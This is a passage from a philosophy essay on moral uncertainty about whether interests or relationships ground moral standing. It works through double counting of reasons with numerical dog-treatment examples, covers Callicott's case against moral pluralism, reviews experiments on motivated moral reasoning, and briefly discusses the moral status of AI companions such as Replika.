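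She accepts that wrongful exclusion could be worse than any of this, since people might dismiss a suffering machine's cries as imitation. But she thinks wrongful exclusion is much less likely, because current AI systems have no pain receptors or hormones, and their training data can explain why they talk about distress.

Her evidence shows that believing in a chatbot's feelings can be dangerous. It is weaker evidence against precautions, because a company can take them without telling anyone that the system is conscious. Her point about resources is harder to answer, because precautions use up time and money whether or not anybody believes the system can feel.

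Being wrong about why a being matters can also do harm. In another of Kaczmarek's examples, someone with a relational view lets an AI system he is attached to take resources from the natural environment, with which he has no emotional relationship.

She offers reasons not to abuse machines even if they have no standing, as Kant did for animals. For example, buying a humanoid robot in order to hurt it may reveal a cruel character. Such reasons would prevent some of the harm of wrongly denying machines standing, but they mainly rule out conduct that looks cruel, so they would do little for a system that suffered silently while its owners treated it politely.

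### Caution in both directions

Someone advised to be cautious still has to decide which mistake to avoid. In an example from Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, there is suggestive evidence that fish feel pain when caught. A government that most wants to avoid hurting fish should restrict fishing, but one that most wants to avoid harming the people who catch, sell and eat fish, or limiting their freedom, should allow it until the evidence is stronger.

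Birch argues that people who deny the sentience of sentient beings tend to do them terrible harm, while those who wrongly assume sentience often do less serious harm that is easier to control. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that this comparison depends on the disputed science of sentience. In their example, a runaway trolley will destroy either a colony of ten million ants or your neighbour, and you can't tell which choice is more cautious without knowing how much ants can suffer.

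The problem is worse when both sides of a choice have a credible ground. The woman can be cautious about betraying an old companion or about ignoring greater suffering at the shelter. If two patients need the last intensive care bed and each matters on some credible view, the inclusive rule supports giving it to each of them. The rule can establish that both patients matter, but the doctor needs another method to choose between them.

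### How far protection could spread

There may be a tiny chance that rocks are conscious and suffer whenever somebody steps on them. Danaher considers the reply that people should ignore such risks, as they do elsewhere in life, but finds it incomplete because people disagree about which risks are tiny. He prefers to weigh the possible harm against the benefits of walking on rocks. The chance that rocks feel pain may be so small, and the benefits so large, that people should keep walking on them. That seems right, but it relies on ordinary expected-value reasoning.

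Large numbers make the problem harder. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong estimate that there are about 10¹⁹ insects. If each has one millionth of a human's capacity for pleasure and pain, and concern should be proportional to that capacity, then insects' interests outweigh humanity's by more than a thousand to one. Even with only a 10 per cent chance that insects have this capacity, their expected total is still over a hundred times the human one, so averaging over the uncertainty doesn't prevent the expansion either.

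Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out another problem with a precautionary rule. People applying it can't assume that every possible harm will happen, because some harms are incompatible. For example, a victim who dies now can't be in pain later.

The result of applying a threshold also depends on how a person counts her theories, as it does with My Favourite Theory. Suppose her threshold is 0.05 and she has a credence of 0.08 in relational views. If she divides it equally between a version based on shared history and one based on a being's present role, each gets 0.04, and a being that matters only on those views loses its protection. Sebo avoids this by applying his threshold to the total chance that a being matters, but this allows very weak grounds to add up. Twenty rival theories with a credence of 0.0001 each would give a total of 0.002, twice his threshold of 0.001.

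In *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025) defend a threshold for invertebrates based on four criteria about the nervous system and four about behaviour. They suggest revisions that would let through fewer animals that can't feel, while keeping the framework precautionary. This reply is useful for insects and crabs because researchers can check the criteria. We have no comparable test for whether relationships ground standing, so people have to set that threshold by judgment.

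Birch's demand for proportionate precautions also limits the expansion. No ordinary citizens' panel would approve razing London to prevent the insect deaths there each year. But Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that nothing in Birch's principles explains why the panel would be right, and that human panels are likely to favour humans. One of them is tempted to conclude that humanity doesn't deserve its usual priority, while the other is more inclined to reject or qualify any principle that implies this.

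Relationships can limit the expansion as well as add to it. Sebo allows people to give some priority to those with whom they have social bonds and those they are better able to help. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong test this with a trolley case in which either a foreign stranger or two ants will be hit. They note that you have no special relationship with the stranger and might even have one with the ants, if the ants come from your garden.

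### Limited protection for uncertain AI

Recent proposals for AI offer something between full protection and none. Mikeda (2026), in *When Should We Protect AI?*, matches a company's duties to the evidence for consciousness, good and bad feelings, awareness of one's own thinking, a continuing sense of self, and agency. Stronger evidence adds duties and gives a system's welfare more weight. Replika remembers its users between conversations, which Mikeda counts as slight evidence of a continuing self, but she finds no credible evidence that it has feelings. She concludes that its makers should document the relevant design decisions and be open with users about the nature of its emotional responses.

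These duties are easy to fulfil, so they would do little harm if Replika has no standing. A person could treat doubt about grounds the same way. The doctor might handle her patient gently on a very small credence but require a much higher one before giving the patient the last intensive care bed. Varying the threshold with the stakes is more sensible than using one threshold for everything, though the more closely she matches protection to probability, the more her rule resembles averaging.

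McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, doubts that thresholds can work for AI, because nobody can say with confidence how likely a system is to be conscious. Some philosophers would avoid the problem by not building systems whose consciousness is uncertain. McClelland objects that people also disagree about which systems those are. *Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research* (2026) adds that companies can't be expected to give up a profitable line of research voluntarily, so such systems may appear anyway.

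McClelland proposes asking whether a system has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious. He compares this with asking whether sharks see in colour. Sharks lack the cells needed to tell colours apart, so they have no experience of colour whether or not they are conscious. Likewise, if researchers could show that an AI system has no states of the relevant kind, they could conclude that it can't suffer before they had explained consciousness. He thinks this question is difficult but that ordinary research can make progress on it. He favours a version of the avoidance strategy based on this question.

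This is a promising way to reduce doubt about suffering, but McClelland assumes for his argument that only sentient beings have standing. If a company followed his advice and built a companion that certainly can't suffer, anyone with some credence in relational views would still have to ask whether its users' attachment gave it standing. Danaher describes a stricter policy that Joanna Bryson defends, which is to build machines only as tools that don't attract moral sympathy. That would avoid both doubts but rule out the artificial friendships that Danaher thinks might help lonely people.

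## Counting the same consideration twice

Anyone who gives weight to more than one ground may double count, which means giving one morally significant consideration separate weight more than once. This makes the case for an option look stronger than it is. The woman with the old dog might note that the treatment would relieve its pain, that it would make the dog more comfortable, and that she would be helping a suffering animal. If she treats these as three separate reasons, she counts the same pain relief three times.

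It is easy to count the same consideration twice when using theories of moral standing, because two theories can describe it in different words. People rarely make this mistake with everyday lists. Someone who likes red things doesn't list both "red" and "bright red" as reasons to buy a toy.

### Telling one consideration from two

Giving a treat to a dog named Pearl would make her happy, make her very happy, make a sentient creature happy, and make a sentient creature happy on a Tuesday. Each of these facts is a reason to give it to her. But if the treat is bad for her cholesterol, and this harm slightly outweighs her pleasure, describing the pleasure in three more ways doesn't make it outweigh the harm.

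Philosophers who study how reasons combine explain this by distinguishing load-bearing reasons, which supply the weight, from derivative reasons. A derivative reason favours an option only because of its connection to a load-bearing reason, so it adds no weight of its own. If Pearl's happiness is the load-bearing reason here, the other facts are derivative reasons.

Reasons can overlap because their descriptions differ only in detail, or because they involve different ways to achieve the same thing. Suppose a button gives Bill two vaccines against one disease, and either vaccine is certain to work. Each vaccine is a reason to press the button, but both together protect Bill no more than one would.

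Overlap can also arise when one fact is relevant to two separate considerations. Suppose you have promised Jones that you will please a dog today, and pressing a button will give a dog a treat. The fact that the dog will get a treat is a reason to press the button, both for the dog's sake and to keep your promise. You may count this fact twice, since the dog's good and your promise each add weight.

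We can tell that the two contributions are distinct because different considerations could defeat them. If Jones releases you from the promise, you still have a reason to benefit the dog. If the treat would please the dog but make it ill tomorrow, giving it might not benefit the dog overall, but you would still be keeping your promise. It would therefore be misleading to say that you have a single, unusually strong reason.

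This sign isn't enough by itself, because a cracked vial would defeat the reason based on one of Bill's vaccines and leave the other, even though those two reasons overlap. A better test is whether the case for acting gets weaker when you imagine one consideration gone and the other intact. Bill would be just as well protected without one of the vaccines, but you would have less reason to press the button if you hadn't made the promise.

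The same test also helps prevent undercounting. If one vaccine goes to Bill and the other to Bob, "it will prevent someone's suffering" describes both benefits, but they count separately because there are two people to protect. Similarly, the woman shouldn't treat the pain of twenty shelter dogs as one consideration just because a single phrase describes it.

Which reasons carry weight depends on the moral theory. The woman might say that the treatment will relieve her companion's pain. If interests are the only ground of standing, the weight comes from the pain, and calling the dog a companion adds nothing to its standing. If relationships are the only ground, the weight comes from the companionship. Her statement can add weight twice only if interests and relationships are both grounds.

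### Adding up rival theories

The woman's promise to her friend showed that adding the scores of rival theories can lead her to make a sacrifice that neither theory supports. Both theories give repaying him 10 points, but they give the full treatment only 5 and 9. The treatment's weighted average of 6.6 is also below 10, but adding its two scores gives 14, so the treatment comes out ahead.

The two views are rival answers to the question of how strongly the dog's standing favours treating it. By adding the answers, she counts the dog's claim once under each explanation, although she believes only one is true. If two doctors independently tell a man his arm is broken, he can be more confident that it is, but he still has one broken arm. Likewise, agreement between moral theories makes it more likely that the dog has a claim on her, but doesn't make that claim stronger.

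The error grows with the number of theories. Suppose she reads about a third view, on which people should be kind to dogs only for the sake of other people. She gives it a credence of 0.05, and the treatment scores 4 on it. Adding that score at full strength raises her total from 14 to 18, although she thinks the view is almost certainly false. If she kept adding scores this way, reading about enough such views would oblige her to spend all her money on her dog. If she instead averages and reduces her other credences in proportion, the total falls slightly, to about 6.5.

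### Overlap when both grounds are real

A pluralist should add the two scores and subtract any overlap. Suppose the treatment would let the dog go on enjoying its owner's company, and this interest accounts for 2 of the 5 points on the interest-based view. If the relational view's 9 points include the same 2, the correct total is 5 + 9 − 2, or 12. A pluralist who forgets the overlap gets 14, and would wrongly approve the treatment if its burdens came to 13.

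The table shows when she should pay for the treatment at different costs, and how the unadjusted sum misleads her.

| Cost on every view | Only interests (5) | Only relationships (9) | Unsure which (6.6) | Both, less the overlap (12) | Unadjusted sum (14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Pay | Pay | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| 6 | Don't pay | Pay | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| 8 | Don't pay | Pay | Don't pay | Pay | Pay |
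| 10 | Don't pay | Don't pay | Don't pay | Pay | Pay |
| 13 | Don't pay | Don't pay | Don't pay | Don't pay | Pay |

She can't assume that the two views overlap just because her company matters in both. Suppose the dog becomes so forgetful that it no longer recognises her or enjoys her company. Its interest-based score drops from 5 to 3. If the relational score also drops, from 9 to 7, both scores included the dog's enjoyment of her company. The unadjusted sum then falls by 4 when something worth only 2 disappears, which means she had counted it twice. But she may think she owes an old companion as much loyalty as ever, whether or not it knows her. In that case the relational score stays at 9, the scores didn't overlap, and the original total of 14 was right.

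The size of the overlap depends on the relational view. Metz's idea of solidarity consists largely of helping the other for the other's sake, so a score based on it may already include most of what the treatment does for the dog. If it includes all 5 interest points, the pluralist's total is 9, the same as the relational score alone. Her total should therefore lie between 9 and 14. The amount to subtract may also be hard to determine if the shared consideration has a different value on each view. If the dog's enjoyment is worth 2 points on one view and 3 on the other, she has to decide how much to count it for before she can count it once.

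She must make the same correction to every option. The full treatment and dividing the money tied at 14 when there was no overlap. If the full treatment would give the dog 2 points' worth of her company and the cheaper treatment only 1, and both views count it, removing the double-counting lowers the totals to 12 and 13, so she should divide the money.

None of this applies to someone who thinks only one ground is real, is unsure which, and averages the two theories. Suppose both theories include the 2 points for company. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, company adds 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 2 = 2 points to the average. The average already counts company only once, so subtracting the overlap would leave it out altogether.

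### Relationships as grounds and as evidence

A relationship can also help someone find out what a being's interests are. After many years, the woman may recognise signs of pain in her dog that a vet would miss. If she therefore raises her estimate of how much the treatment would help, she is using the relationship as evidence. She may also treat the relationship as a ground, since that is a different role. But she shouldn't add a further point for knowing the dog so well, because that knowledge counts only as evidence and her estimate already reflects it.

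Double counting is harder to notice when a relationship affects a person's intuitions. Sebo (2019), reviewing Shelly Kagan's *How to Count Animals, more or less*, warns that people may judge humans to have a higher intrinsic status partly for reasons unrelated to their intrinsic features. People know more about how to help other humans, can help them more easily, and have reciprocal relationships with them. Each of these facts might strengthen people's duties to humans without showing that humans matter more in themselves.

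The same confusion could change the woman's decision even if she averages correctly. Suppose her affection for the old dog leads her to score the full treatment at 7 on the interest-based view, although the suffering it would relieve warrants only a 5. The average rises from 6.6 to 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 9, or 7.8, which exceeds the 7.0 for dividing the money. Any interest-based score above about 5.7 would also put the full treatment ahead. Her relationship with the dog is then counted twice, because the relational score already includes it. To guard against this, she could ask what interest-based score she would give if a stranger owned the dog and the medical facts were the same.

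Special duties can cause a similar problem. An interest-based theorist may accept that owners have a duty to their own pets. Here that duty is worth 3 points and raises the treatment's score on the interest-based view to 8. The relational score of 9, which is based on the woman's years with the dog, may already include this duty. If it does, the weighted average is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 9, or 8.4, and adding 3 to the relational score as well would raise it to 9.6 and lead her to wrongly accept a cost of 9.

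A user's bond with a companion chatbot may be no evidence that the chatbot can feel. Suppose a user starts with a credence of 0.02 that his chatbot can feel, then raises it to 0.2 because he can't believe he would feel so close to something without feelings. If he has a credence of 0.4 in a relational view on which their bond is enough for moral standing, and 0.6 in the interest-based view, his credence that the chatbot has standing rises from 0.412 to 0.52. But if its designers built it to encourage attachment, he would probably feel just as close to it whether or not it could feel. He should therefore go back to 0.02 and count the bond only under the relational view.

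He should also check whether his pieces of evidence have the same source. If two friends recommend a film because they read the same review, the second recommendation adds little. The chatbot's messages about being lonely and his own sense that it is lonely may also share a source.

### Counting a combined theory again under its parts

Suppose the woman again treats pluralism as a third theory, this time with a credence of 0.5 that interests are the only ground, 0.3 that relationships are the only ground, and 0.2 that both are. With the overlap of 2 points, pluralism scores the treatment at 12, so the average is:

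0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × 12 = 7.6

She could easily go wrong by asking herself the wrong questions. If she asks how likely it is that interests are a ground, the answer is 0.7, because that includes the possibility that both are. In the same way, her credence that relationships are a ground is 0.5. If she then adds pluralism as a separate theory with a credence of 0.2, she gets:

0.7 × 5 + 0.5 × 9 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.4

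She would now accept a cost of 10, which she should reject. The calculation counts her credence in pluralism three times, once for pluralism itself and once for each of its two parts. As a result, the three weights add up to 1.4, although only one of the three theories can be true. Dividing the result by 1.4 doesn't fix the error. It gives about 7.4, which is too low because pluralism then has a weight of only one seventh.

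The figures 0.7 and 0.5 do belong in the shorter calculation, which has no separate term for pluralism. It gives 0.7 × 5 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.0, and subtracting the expected overlap of 0.2 × 2 gives 7.6 again. Either calculation is correct, but she mustn't combine them.

She may not be able to tell from a theory's name where it belongs. Delon, for example, treats capacities as fundamental but lets relationships affect a being's status. If she gives his view a credence of its own, she should subtract that amount from her credence in the theories based on a single ground. Otherwise, she will count it twice simply because his view resembles both kinds of single-ground theory.

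### Greater capacities and greater weight

Philosophers also disagree about double counting when they compare beings with different mental capacities. Kagan, in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, opposes what he calls unitarianism, the view that similar interests count equally whoever has them. He defends a hierarchy in which animals count, but for less than people do. He argues that the features that give beings moral standing come in degrees, and that beings with more of those features should count for more unless there is some special explanation why they shouldn't. He uses "status" for how much a being counts, not whether it counts at all.

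Brouwer and van der Deijl write in *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?* (2020) that Kagan agrees with unitarians that a person usually has more to lose than a mouse, because a person's life contains more valuable goods, such as deeper relationships and greater knowledge. But he holds that welfare also counts for more when it belongs to a being with greater psychological capacities. One formula he discusses multiplies a being's welfare by its moral status.

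Suppose a person's richer emotions mean she gains ten times as much welfare from being rescued as a mouse does. If the same emotional capacity also gives her ten times the status, rescuing her counts a hundred times as much. A single difference in capacity has increased both the size of the gain and the weight of each unit of welfare. Sebo allows that we should perhaps favour a human who has more welfare at stake, but thinks we shouldn't also give that welfare extra weight.

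A defender of hierarchy can avoid the charge by basing status on characteristics that don't determine a being's capacity for welfare. For instance, emotional depth might affect how much a being can gain or lose, while autonomy affects its status. The two factors of ten would then have different sources. Critics may doubt that a characteristic unrelated to what is good or bad for a being could affect how we should treat that being. Defenders who accept Mogensen's argument that autonomy deserves respect apart from welfare can answer this doubt, but those who think only welfare matters cannot.

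The characteristics may be difficult to separate. Brouwer and van der Deijl report that Kagan thinks the capacities relevant to status could be those needed for welfare or those needed for agency, and that the choice makes little practical difference. The ability to plan, for example, gives someone more to lose by dying, and it may also entitle her to run her own life. This overlap isn't necessarily an error, because one ability can serve two considerations, as the dog's treat did, but the defender has to show that the considerations are separate.

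McMahan (2021), in *Suffering and Moral Status*, describes two cases that help show this. One is a woman who wants to go on living, although she understands that her remaining life will contain much more bad than good. Killing her painlessly might not harm her, but it would wrong her, so the reason to respect her remains when the reason based on her welfare is gone. The other case involves "unconnected individuals", which can feel pleasure and pain but have no memories, desires or other psychological links to their past or future. McMahan thinks it makes no difference if one of them ceases to exist and an identical one replaces it. But its pain is still bad, so the reason based on welfare can exist without any reason based on status.

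These cases are good evidence that respect and welfare are separate considerations in decisions about killing, but weaker evidence that status affects how much pain matters. DeGrazia asks how intelligence could be relevant to how much a given amount of pain matters, and McMahan himself finds it less intuitive that a cow's physical suffering matters less than a person's equal suffering. He adds that an injury can be worse for an intelligent being in other ways, for example if it stops a person from doing what she values. But a unitarian can already include that in the size of the harm.

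Kagan's test is to imagine that a person and an animal have the same amount of welfare at stake. Brouwer and van der Deijl report that he is inclined to help the person. This is the right kind of test, because if the stakes are equal, only status could explain the preference. But it is hard to carry out, because people may still picture the person as having more to lose. Sebo, like DeGrazia and Millum, suspects that such intuitions are biased, partly because people underestimate animals' capacities. He thinks people can't fix this simply by raising their estimates, because the same biases would affect how far they raised them.

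Kagan has another argument for hierarchy that is less open to the charge of double counting. If benefits matter more when they go to those who are worse off, and mice have much less welfare than people, then a unitarian may have to devote most of her efforts to helping mice. Giving mice a lower status avoids this. People's greater capacity for welfare makes them better off, which lowers their priority, and their higher status offsets this rather than giving them a second advantage. Brouwer and van der Deijl reply that unitarians can resist the claim that their view demands too much.

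### How to check a case

Someone combining grounds can avoid most of these errors by working in this order:

1. List what is actually at stake, such as the dog's pain or her loyalty to it, instead of the names of theories.
2. For each pair of items, imagine one gone and the other intact. If the case for acting doesn't weaken, the missing item added no weight.
3. Use evidence to set the size of an item, and don't list it as a further reason.
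4. List the theories so that only one can be true, with pluralism as a separate theory, and check that the credences add up to 1.
5. Score each option on each theory, counting each item at most once unless it serves separate considerations.
6. Average the totals without subtracting any further overlap.

The average can never be higher than the highest score any theory gives, so a higher result must be a mistake. But a lower result can still be wrong. The mistaken total of 10.4, for instance, is below pluralism's score of 12, so she would notice the error only by adding up the credences.

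Suppose a nurse lists four reasons not to neglect a permanently unconscious patient: she is a wife, her husband loves her, her family would be upset, and she once asked for good care. If being a wife matters here only because of the bond with her husband, the first two reasons are one consideration. The family's distress is a separate consideration, because the other reasons would remain even if the family never found out and so were never upset, though it concerns their welfare and not the patient's standing. Her request is also separate from the first two reasons, since it would still count if she had never married.

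This procedure works best when considerations add up, but sometimes one changes the strength of another. Heat and rain are each a reason not to go for a run, but the case against running can be weaker when it is both hot and raining, because the rain makes the heat less unpleasant. Taking away the rain would then strengthen the case against running, but this does not show that rain is never a reason to stay at home.

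A relationship may also multiply the importance of a being's interests. Suppose the dog's pain is worth 5 points, and their years together make it 1.8 times as important to the woman, for a total of 9. Without the relationship the total falls by 4, and without the pain it falls by 9. Those losses add up to 13, which is more than the total. A pluralist who added the 5 and the 9 as separate contributions would get 14, counting the 5 twice. By contrast, in the pluralist case with an overlap, the total of 12 falls by 3 if interests aren't a ground and by 7 if relationships aren't. Those losses add up to 10, which is 2 less than the total because of the overlap.

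McMahan considers the same choice between adding and multiplying for status and suffering. In his example, an unconnected individual faces suffering of −100 and a person faces suffering of −90. If the person's status doubles the importance of her suffering, preventing it counts as much as preventing suffering of −180. McMahan suspects that the reasons add up, but thinks the reason based on status must at least grow stronger as the suffering gets worse. Otherwise, being a person would add as much to the reason to prevent a stubbed toe as to the reason to prevent a month of agony.

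Other theories don't give reasons weights that can be added or multiplied. Respect for autonomy may rule out an operation however much good it would do, and a relational view may rank options without scoring them. The woman can still check whether any theory she takes seriously, including pluralism, supports paying for the treatment at this price. If they all reject it, she shouldn't pay, however many reasons she has listed.

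## Switching between grounds to suit the case

Someone who accepts both interests and relationships as grounds for moral concern can reach whatever conclusion she likes by appealing to interests in one case and relationships in the next, even if she counts each consideration only once. This is called opportunistic switching. For example, a man might refuse to help a stray dog because he has no relationship with it, then expect his neighbours to put up with his own dog's barking because the dog suffers when he shuts it indoors. Either reason could be a good one, but he has chosen each because it gives him what he wants.

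### Callicott's charge against Stone

In *The Case against Moral Pluralism*, Callicott (1990) attacks the legal scholar Christopher Stone's proposal that a person should use whichever moral theory best suits the problem. Stone argued that this is necessary because no single theory can deal with people, animals, species and ecosystems. In examples that Callicott (1999) repeats in *Silencing Philosophers*, a United States senator would be a utilitarian about public policy, a Kantian in private life, and a believer in animal rights when dealing with animals. On environmental questions, the senator would follow Aldo Leopold's land ethic, which judges actions by whether they preserve the integrity, stability and beauty of the community of living things.

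Stone thought there could still be right answers. As Domsky (2001) explains in *Evaluating Callicott's Attack on Stone's Moral Pluralism*, Stone expected many problems to call for only one theory, and he expected that when several were relevant, they would often agree. Where the theories disagreed, he thought it was too much to expect a moral philosophy to settle every dilemma.

Domsky illustrates Callicott's objections with a bison stuck in a frozen river. Concern for animal welfare favours pulling it out, while an ethic centred on ecosystems favours leaving it to natural selection. A passer-by who accepts both theories equally has no way to decide between them, so he might choose the more convenient one and leave the bison to drown because he doesn't want to get wet. Callicott worries that Stone's approach would provide a "sophisticated scoundrel with a bag of tricks" for excusing self-interest.

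Callicott's deeper objection, in *Moral Monism in Environmental Ethics Defended* (1994), is that each moral theory belongs to a whole moral philosophy, which includes an account of human psychology, the highest good and what it takes to matter morally. Kant, Bentham and Leopold contradict one another on these points, so someone who moves between their theories has to accept contradictory philosophies, either all at once or in turn. Callicott doesn't object to different people holding different theories, or to one person applying several principles from the same theory.

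The objection about contradiction is less serious for the woman with the old dog, because she doesn't believe both theories. She thinks one is true and isn't sure which, just as a doctor can take two diagnoses seriously without believing that her patient has both diseases. But a doctor who switched between treatments depending on which drug was closer would be treating her patient badly. The woman could make the same mistake by using whichever theory suited her at the time, so the objection about convenience still applies to her.

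### Duties from membership in communities

Callicott wants a single moral philosophy that can produce many different duties. On his view, which is in effect relational, duties come from belonging to communities, and a person belongs to several at once, including a family, a nation, the mixed community of people and domestic animals, and the ecosystems around her. He traces the idea to David Hume and Adam Smith, who based morality on feelings such as sympathy; to Darwin, who explained those feelings by evolution; and to Leopold, who extended them to the land.

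These memberships can also conflict. Callicott describes the agony of deciding against tenure for a friend who was a less than brilliant colleague. He had a professional duty to maintain academic standards and a duty as a friend to help. He says it helped to describe both duties in the common vocabulary of community. That may be true, but a shared vocabulary doesn't show which duty is stronger.

Callicott later proposed a rule for such conflicts. According to Domsky, it gives priority to a person's older and closer communities unless members of the others have stronger interests at stake. Domsky finds this too vague, because a person still has to rank her communities and decide what makes an interest stronger. The woman with the old dog would have to do both, since the dog belongs to her household, the closer community, but the shelter dogs may have the stronger interest in her money. The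 rule also brings interests back into a theory that derives duties from membership, so Callicott's one philosophy still leaves her weighing membership against interests.

### Whether the objections apply to Callicott too

Varner (1991), in *No Holism without Pluralism*, accuses Callicott of needing the same divided outlook that he criticises in Stone. Varner argues that if an ecosystem matters in its own right, the reason must be very different from the one people usually give for why a human being matters. Domsky reports Peter Wenz's reply that Callicott need not accept the usual reason. He could hold that people and ecosystems both matter because they belong to our communities.

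In *Minimal, Moderate, and Extreme Moral Pluralism* (1993), Wenz accepts Callicott's case against Stone's pluralism, which Wenz calls extreme, and adds that such pluralism is inconsistent with integrity. But he defends moderate pluralism, a single theory with several independent principles and no master principle from which the rest follow, and he thinks Callicott's own theory is of this kind. Callicott replies that he never objected to having several principles, only to having several theories.

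Wenz holds that a principle applies wherever it is relevant. If keeping promises matters, it matters both for promises a person makes as a senator and for those they make as a friend. Stone instead assigns principles to areas of life, so a principle that applies in one area may have no force in another.

Brennan (1992), in *Moral Pluralism and the Environment*, sees nothing inconsistent in using different considerations in different areas. Someone can judge public policy by its overall benefits but never ask whether breaking a promise to a friend would do more good. It may be kind to kill a badly injured animal quickly, right to keep a person in extreme pain alive, and right to restrain a vandal attacking a tree, although the tree feels nothing. Brennan doubts that any one set of considerations explains all three judgments.

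Brennan also denies that a rational choice needs a common measure. He sometimes prefers Schumann and sometimes Chopin, and he can't put the two in a single order. The example is less reassuring about the old dog, because a person may choose music by mood, but the woman shouldn't let her mood decide whether the dog gets treatment. Brennan also mentions Mark Sagoff's example of a driver who bribes a judge to keep his licence and later votes the judge out for corruption. Sagoff uses it to show that people have different preferences as consumers and as citizens, but it also illustrates what worries Callicott.

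Brennan is more interested in another kind of pluralism, in which people can view the same case from several perspectives. One perspective may dominate in some kinds of case, but the others still apply. This version leaves less room for opportunism, because a person can't dismiss the bison's pain merely by calling the case an environmental one.

Domsky argues that Callicott's objections all fail, and that if they succeeded they would count equally against Callicott. A selfish person can choose the community that suits him as easily as the theory that suits him. The passer-by who doesn't want to get wet could say that his duties as a member of the ecosystem come before his duties to a fellow animal. Domsky also sees no reason to think pluralists are less honest than other people. Callicott had already conceded much of this in 1990, in a passage he later quoted. He wrote that a skilled and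 unscrupulous advocate can use moral philosophy of any sort, "monistic no less than pluralistic", to justify almost anything. He also allowed that having several theories might help people of good will act better.

Domsky says that Stone does have a way to settle conflicts between duties, through careful reflection on one's moral intuitions. He adds that some philosophers with a single theory, such as W. D. Ross, also accept that duties can conflict without a formula to resolve them. He agrees with Jim Cheney that Callicott could rank his communities only if they all belonged to a larger community that set the priorities.

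Domsky is persuasive about temptation and conflicts, but less so when he plays down the difference between Stone and Wenz. He argues that a principle Stone leaves out of some area of life has a weight of zero there, and that Wenz also gives no weight to irrelevant principles. But the bison is both an animal and part of an ecosystem. If the passer-by can assign the case to one area, he can ignore the bison's pain by choosing the convenient one. If every relevant principle applies, he has to claim that leaving nature alone outweighs the pain, and others can challenge that claim. The proposal to use properties when making common rules and relationships when examining one's own values has a similar weakness, since someone has to say which kind of problem she faces.

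### Experiments on convenient principles

Psychologists have studied whether people choose principles to suit themselves. In *The motivated use of moral principles*, Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009) ran five studies in the United States. Participants read about someone who causes or allows innocent deaths for a greater good. They then rated whether this was right and whether they agreed with general principles, such as never killing innocent people even if the result is better.

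| Participants | What varied | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 88 students | Throwing "Chip Ellsworth III" in front of a trolley to save 100 members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra, or "Tyrone Payton" to save 100 members of the New York Philharmonic | Liberals were more willing to accept the sacrifice of Chip |
| 96 students and 80 other adults | Throwing a dying man named Chip or Tyrone off an overloaded lifeboat | Liberals were more willing to accept the sacrifice of Chip |
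| 38 students | Both trolley stories, in either order | Students judged the second story almost exactly as they had judged the first |
| 144 students | An American attack that kills Iraqi civilians, or an Iraqi attack that kills American civilians | Conservatives were more willing to accept Iraqi deaths |
| 92 students | The same attacks, after a word puzzle about patriotism or multiculturalism | The patriotic puzzle made students more willing to accept Iraqi deaths |

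The researchers chose the names to suggest that Chip was white and Tyrone was black. In an earlier survey of 238 students, 87 per cent had said that a victim's race was irrelevant to such decisions, and the same percentage said this of nationality. In the lifeboat study, 92 per cent of the adults asked said that a different race wouldn't have changed their answers. Many participants therefore seem to have applied a general principle unevenly without realising it.

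In the most useful study here, students read both trolley stories. The correlation between their two sets of answers was 0.98, and 24 of the 38 students gave identical ratings both times. They evidently thought the principle should apply to both men. Seeing both cases made their answers consistent, but the order still mattered. Liberals who read about Tyrone first tended to reject both sacrifices, while those who read about Chip first were more willing to accept both. This order effect is uncertain, though, because the published test appears to count each student's two nearly identical answers as separate observations, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

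There are other reasons for caution. The war stories varied the attackers as well as the victims, so some conservatives may have been judging the two armies rather than the value of the victims' lives. The word puzzles had a modest effect, with average ratings of 4.17 and 3.59 out of 7 in the version with Iraqi victims, and the key statistical result was borderline. Later attempts to repeat experiments with similar puzzles have often failed.

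Piazza and Loughnan (2016), in *When Meat Gets Personal, Animals' Minds Matter Less*, come closer to the subject of moral standing. They first asked 59 Americans about "trablans", an invented species on another planet. Of those told that trablans were intelligent, 93.5 per cent voted against hunting them for food, compared with 60.7 per cent of those told they were unintelligent. In two further studies, British pork eaters read that an animal was either clever or not. They then rated how wrong it was to eat the animal, and how bad and how guilty they would feel about eating it and about its treatment. Some participants instead predicted how John, an imaginary man who loves bacon, would react. The table shows average scores out of 100, where higher scores mean more moral concern.

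| Animal and point of view | Described as intelligent | Described as unintelligent |
|---|---|---|
| 143 participants: pigs | 52.7 | 43.7 |
| 143 participants: tapirs, which people eat in Asia and South America | 78.3 | 62.2 |
| 143 participants: trablans | 77.2 | 54.4 |
| 117 participants: pigs, from the participant's own point of view | 42.9 | 33.5 |
| 117 participants: pigs, from John's point of view | 59.6 | 29.3 |

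Piazza and Loughnan conclude that people treat intelligence as relevant until it threatens their own habits. The study of three animals supports this only weakly. Intelligence had a statistically reliable effect for tapirs and trablans but not for pigs, but the difference between the effect for pigs and the effect for the others, which is the proper test, was not reliable (p = 0.32). The comparison with John is better evidence because the difference there was reliable (p = 0.018), and Piazza and Loughnan found it again in combined data from 168 people. However, participants may have overestimated how much facts would change John's mind, which is a different mistake from ignoring facts to suit oneself.

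Independent replications of either set of experiments are hard to find, but there is one of a related finding, that people attribute less of a mind to animals they eat. Chambers (2024), in *Confirmatory evidence that the denial of animal minds explains the "meat paradox"*, recommends this preregistered replication of a 2012 study by Bastian and colleagues. The replication supports the general idea that eating habits affect how people think about animals, but denying that a pig is intelligent is different from accepting that it is and then ignoring the fact.

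None of these experiments tested whether people switch between interests and relationships. Uhlmann and colleagues studied the choice between saving the most lives and refusing to kill. Piazza and Loughnan studied one property, intelligence, which a person who thinks that only sentience matters might ignore on principle. The experiments also didn't compare pluralists with people who hold a single theory, so the results can't confirm Callicott's fear that pluralism makes the temptation worse.

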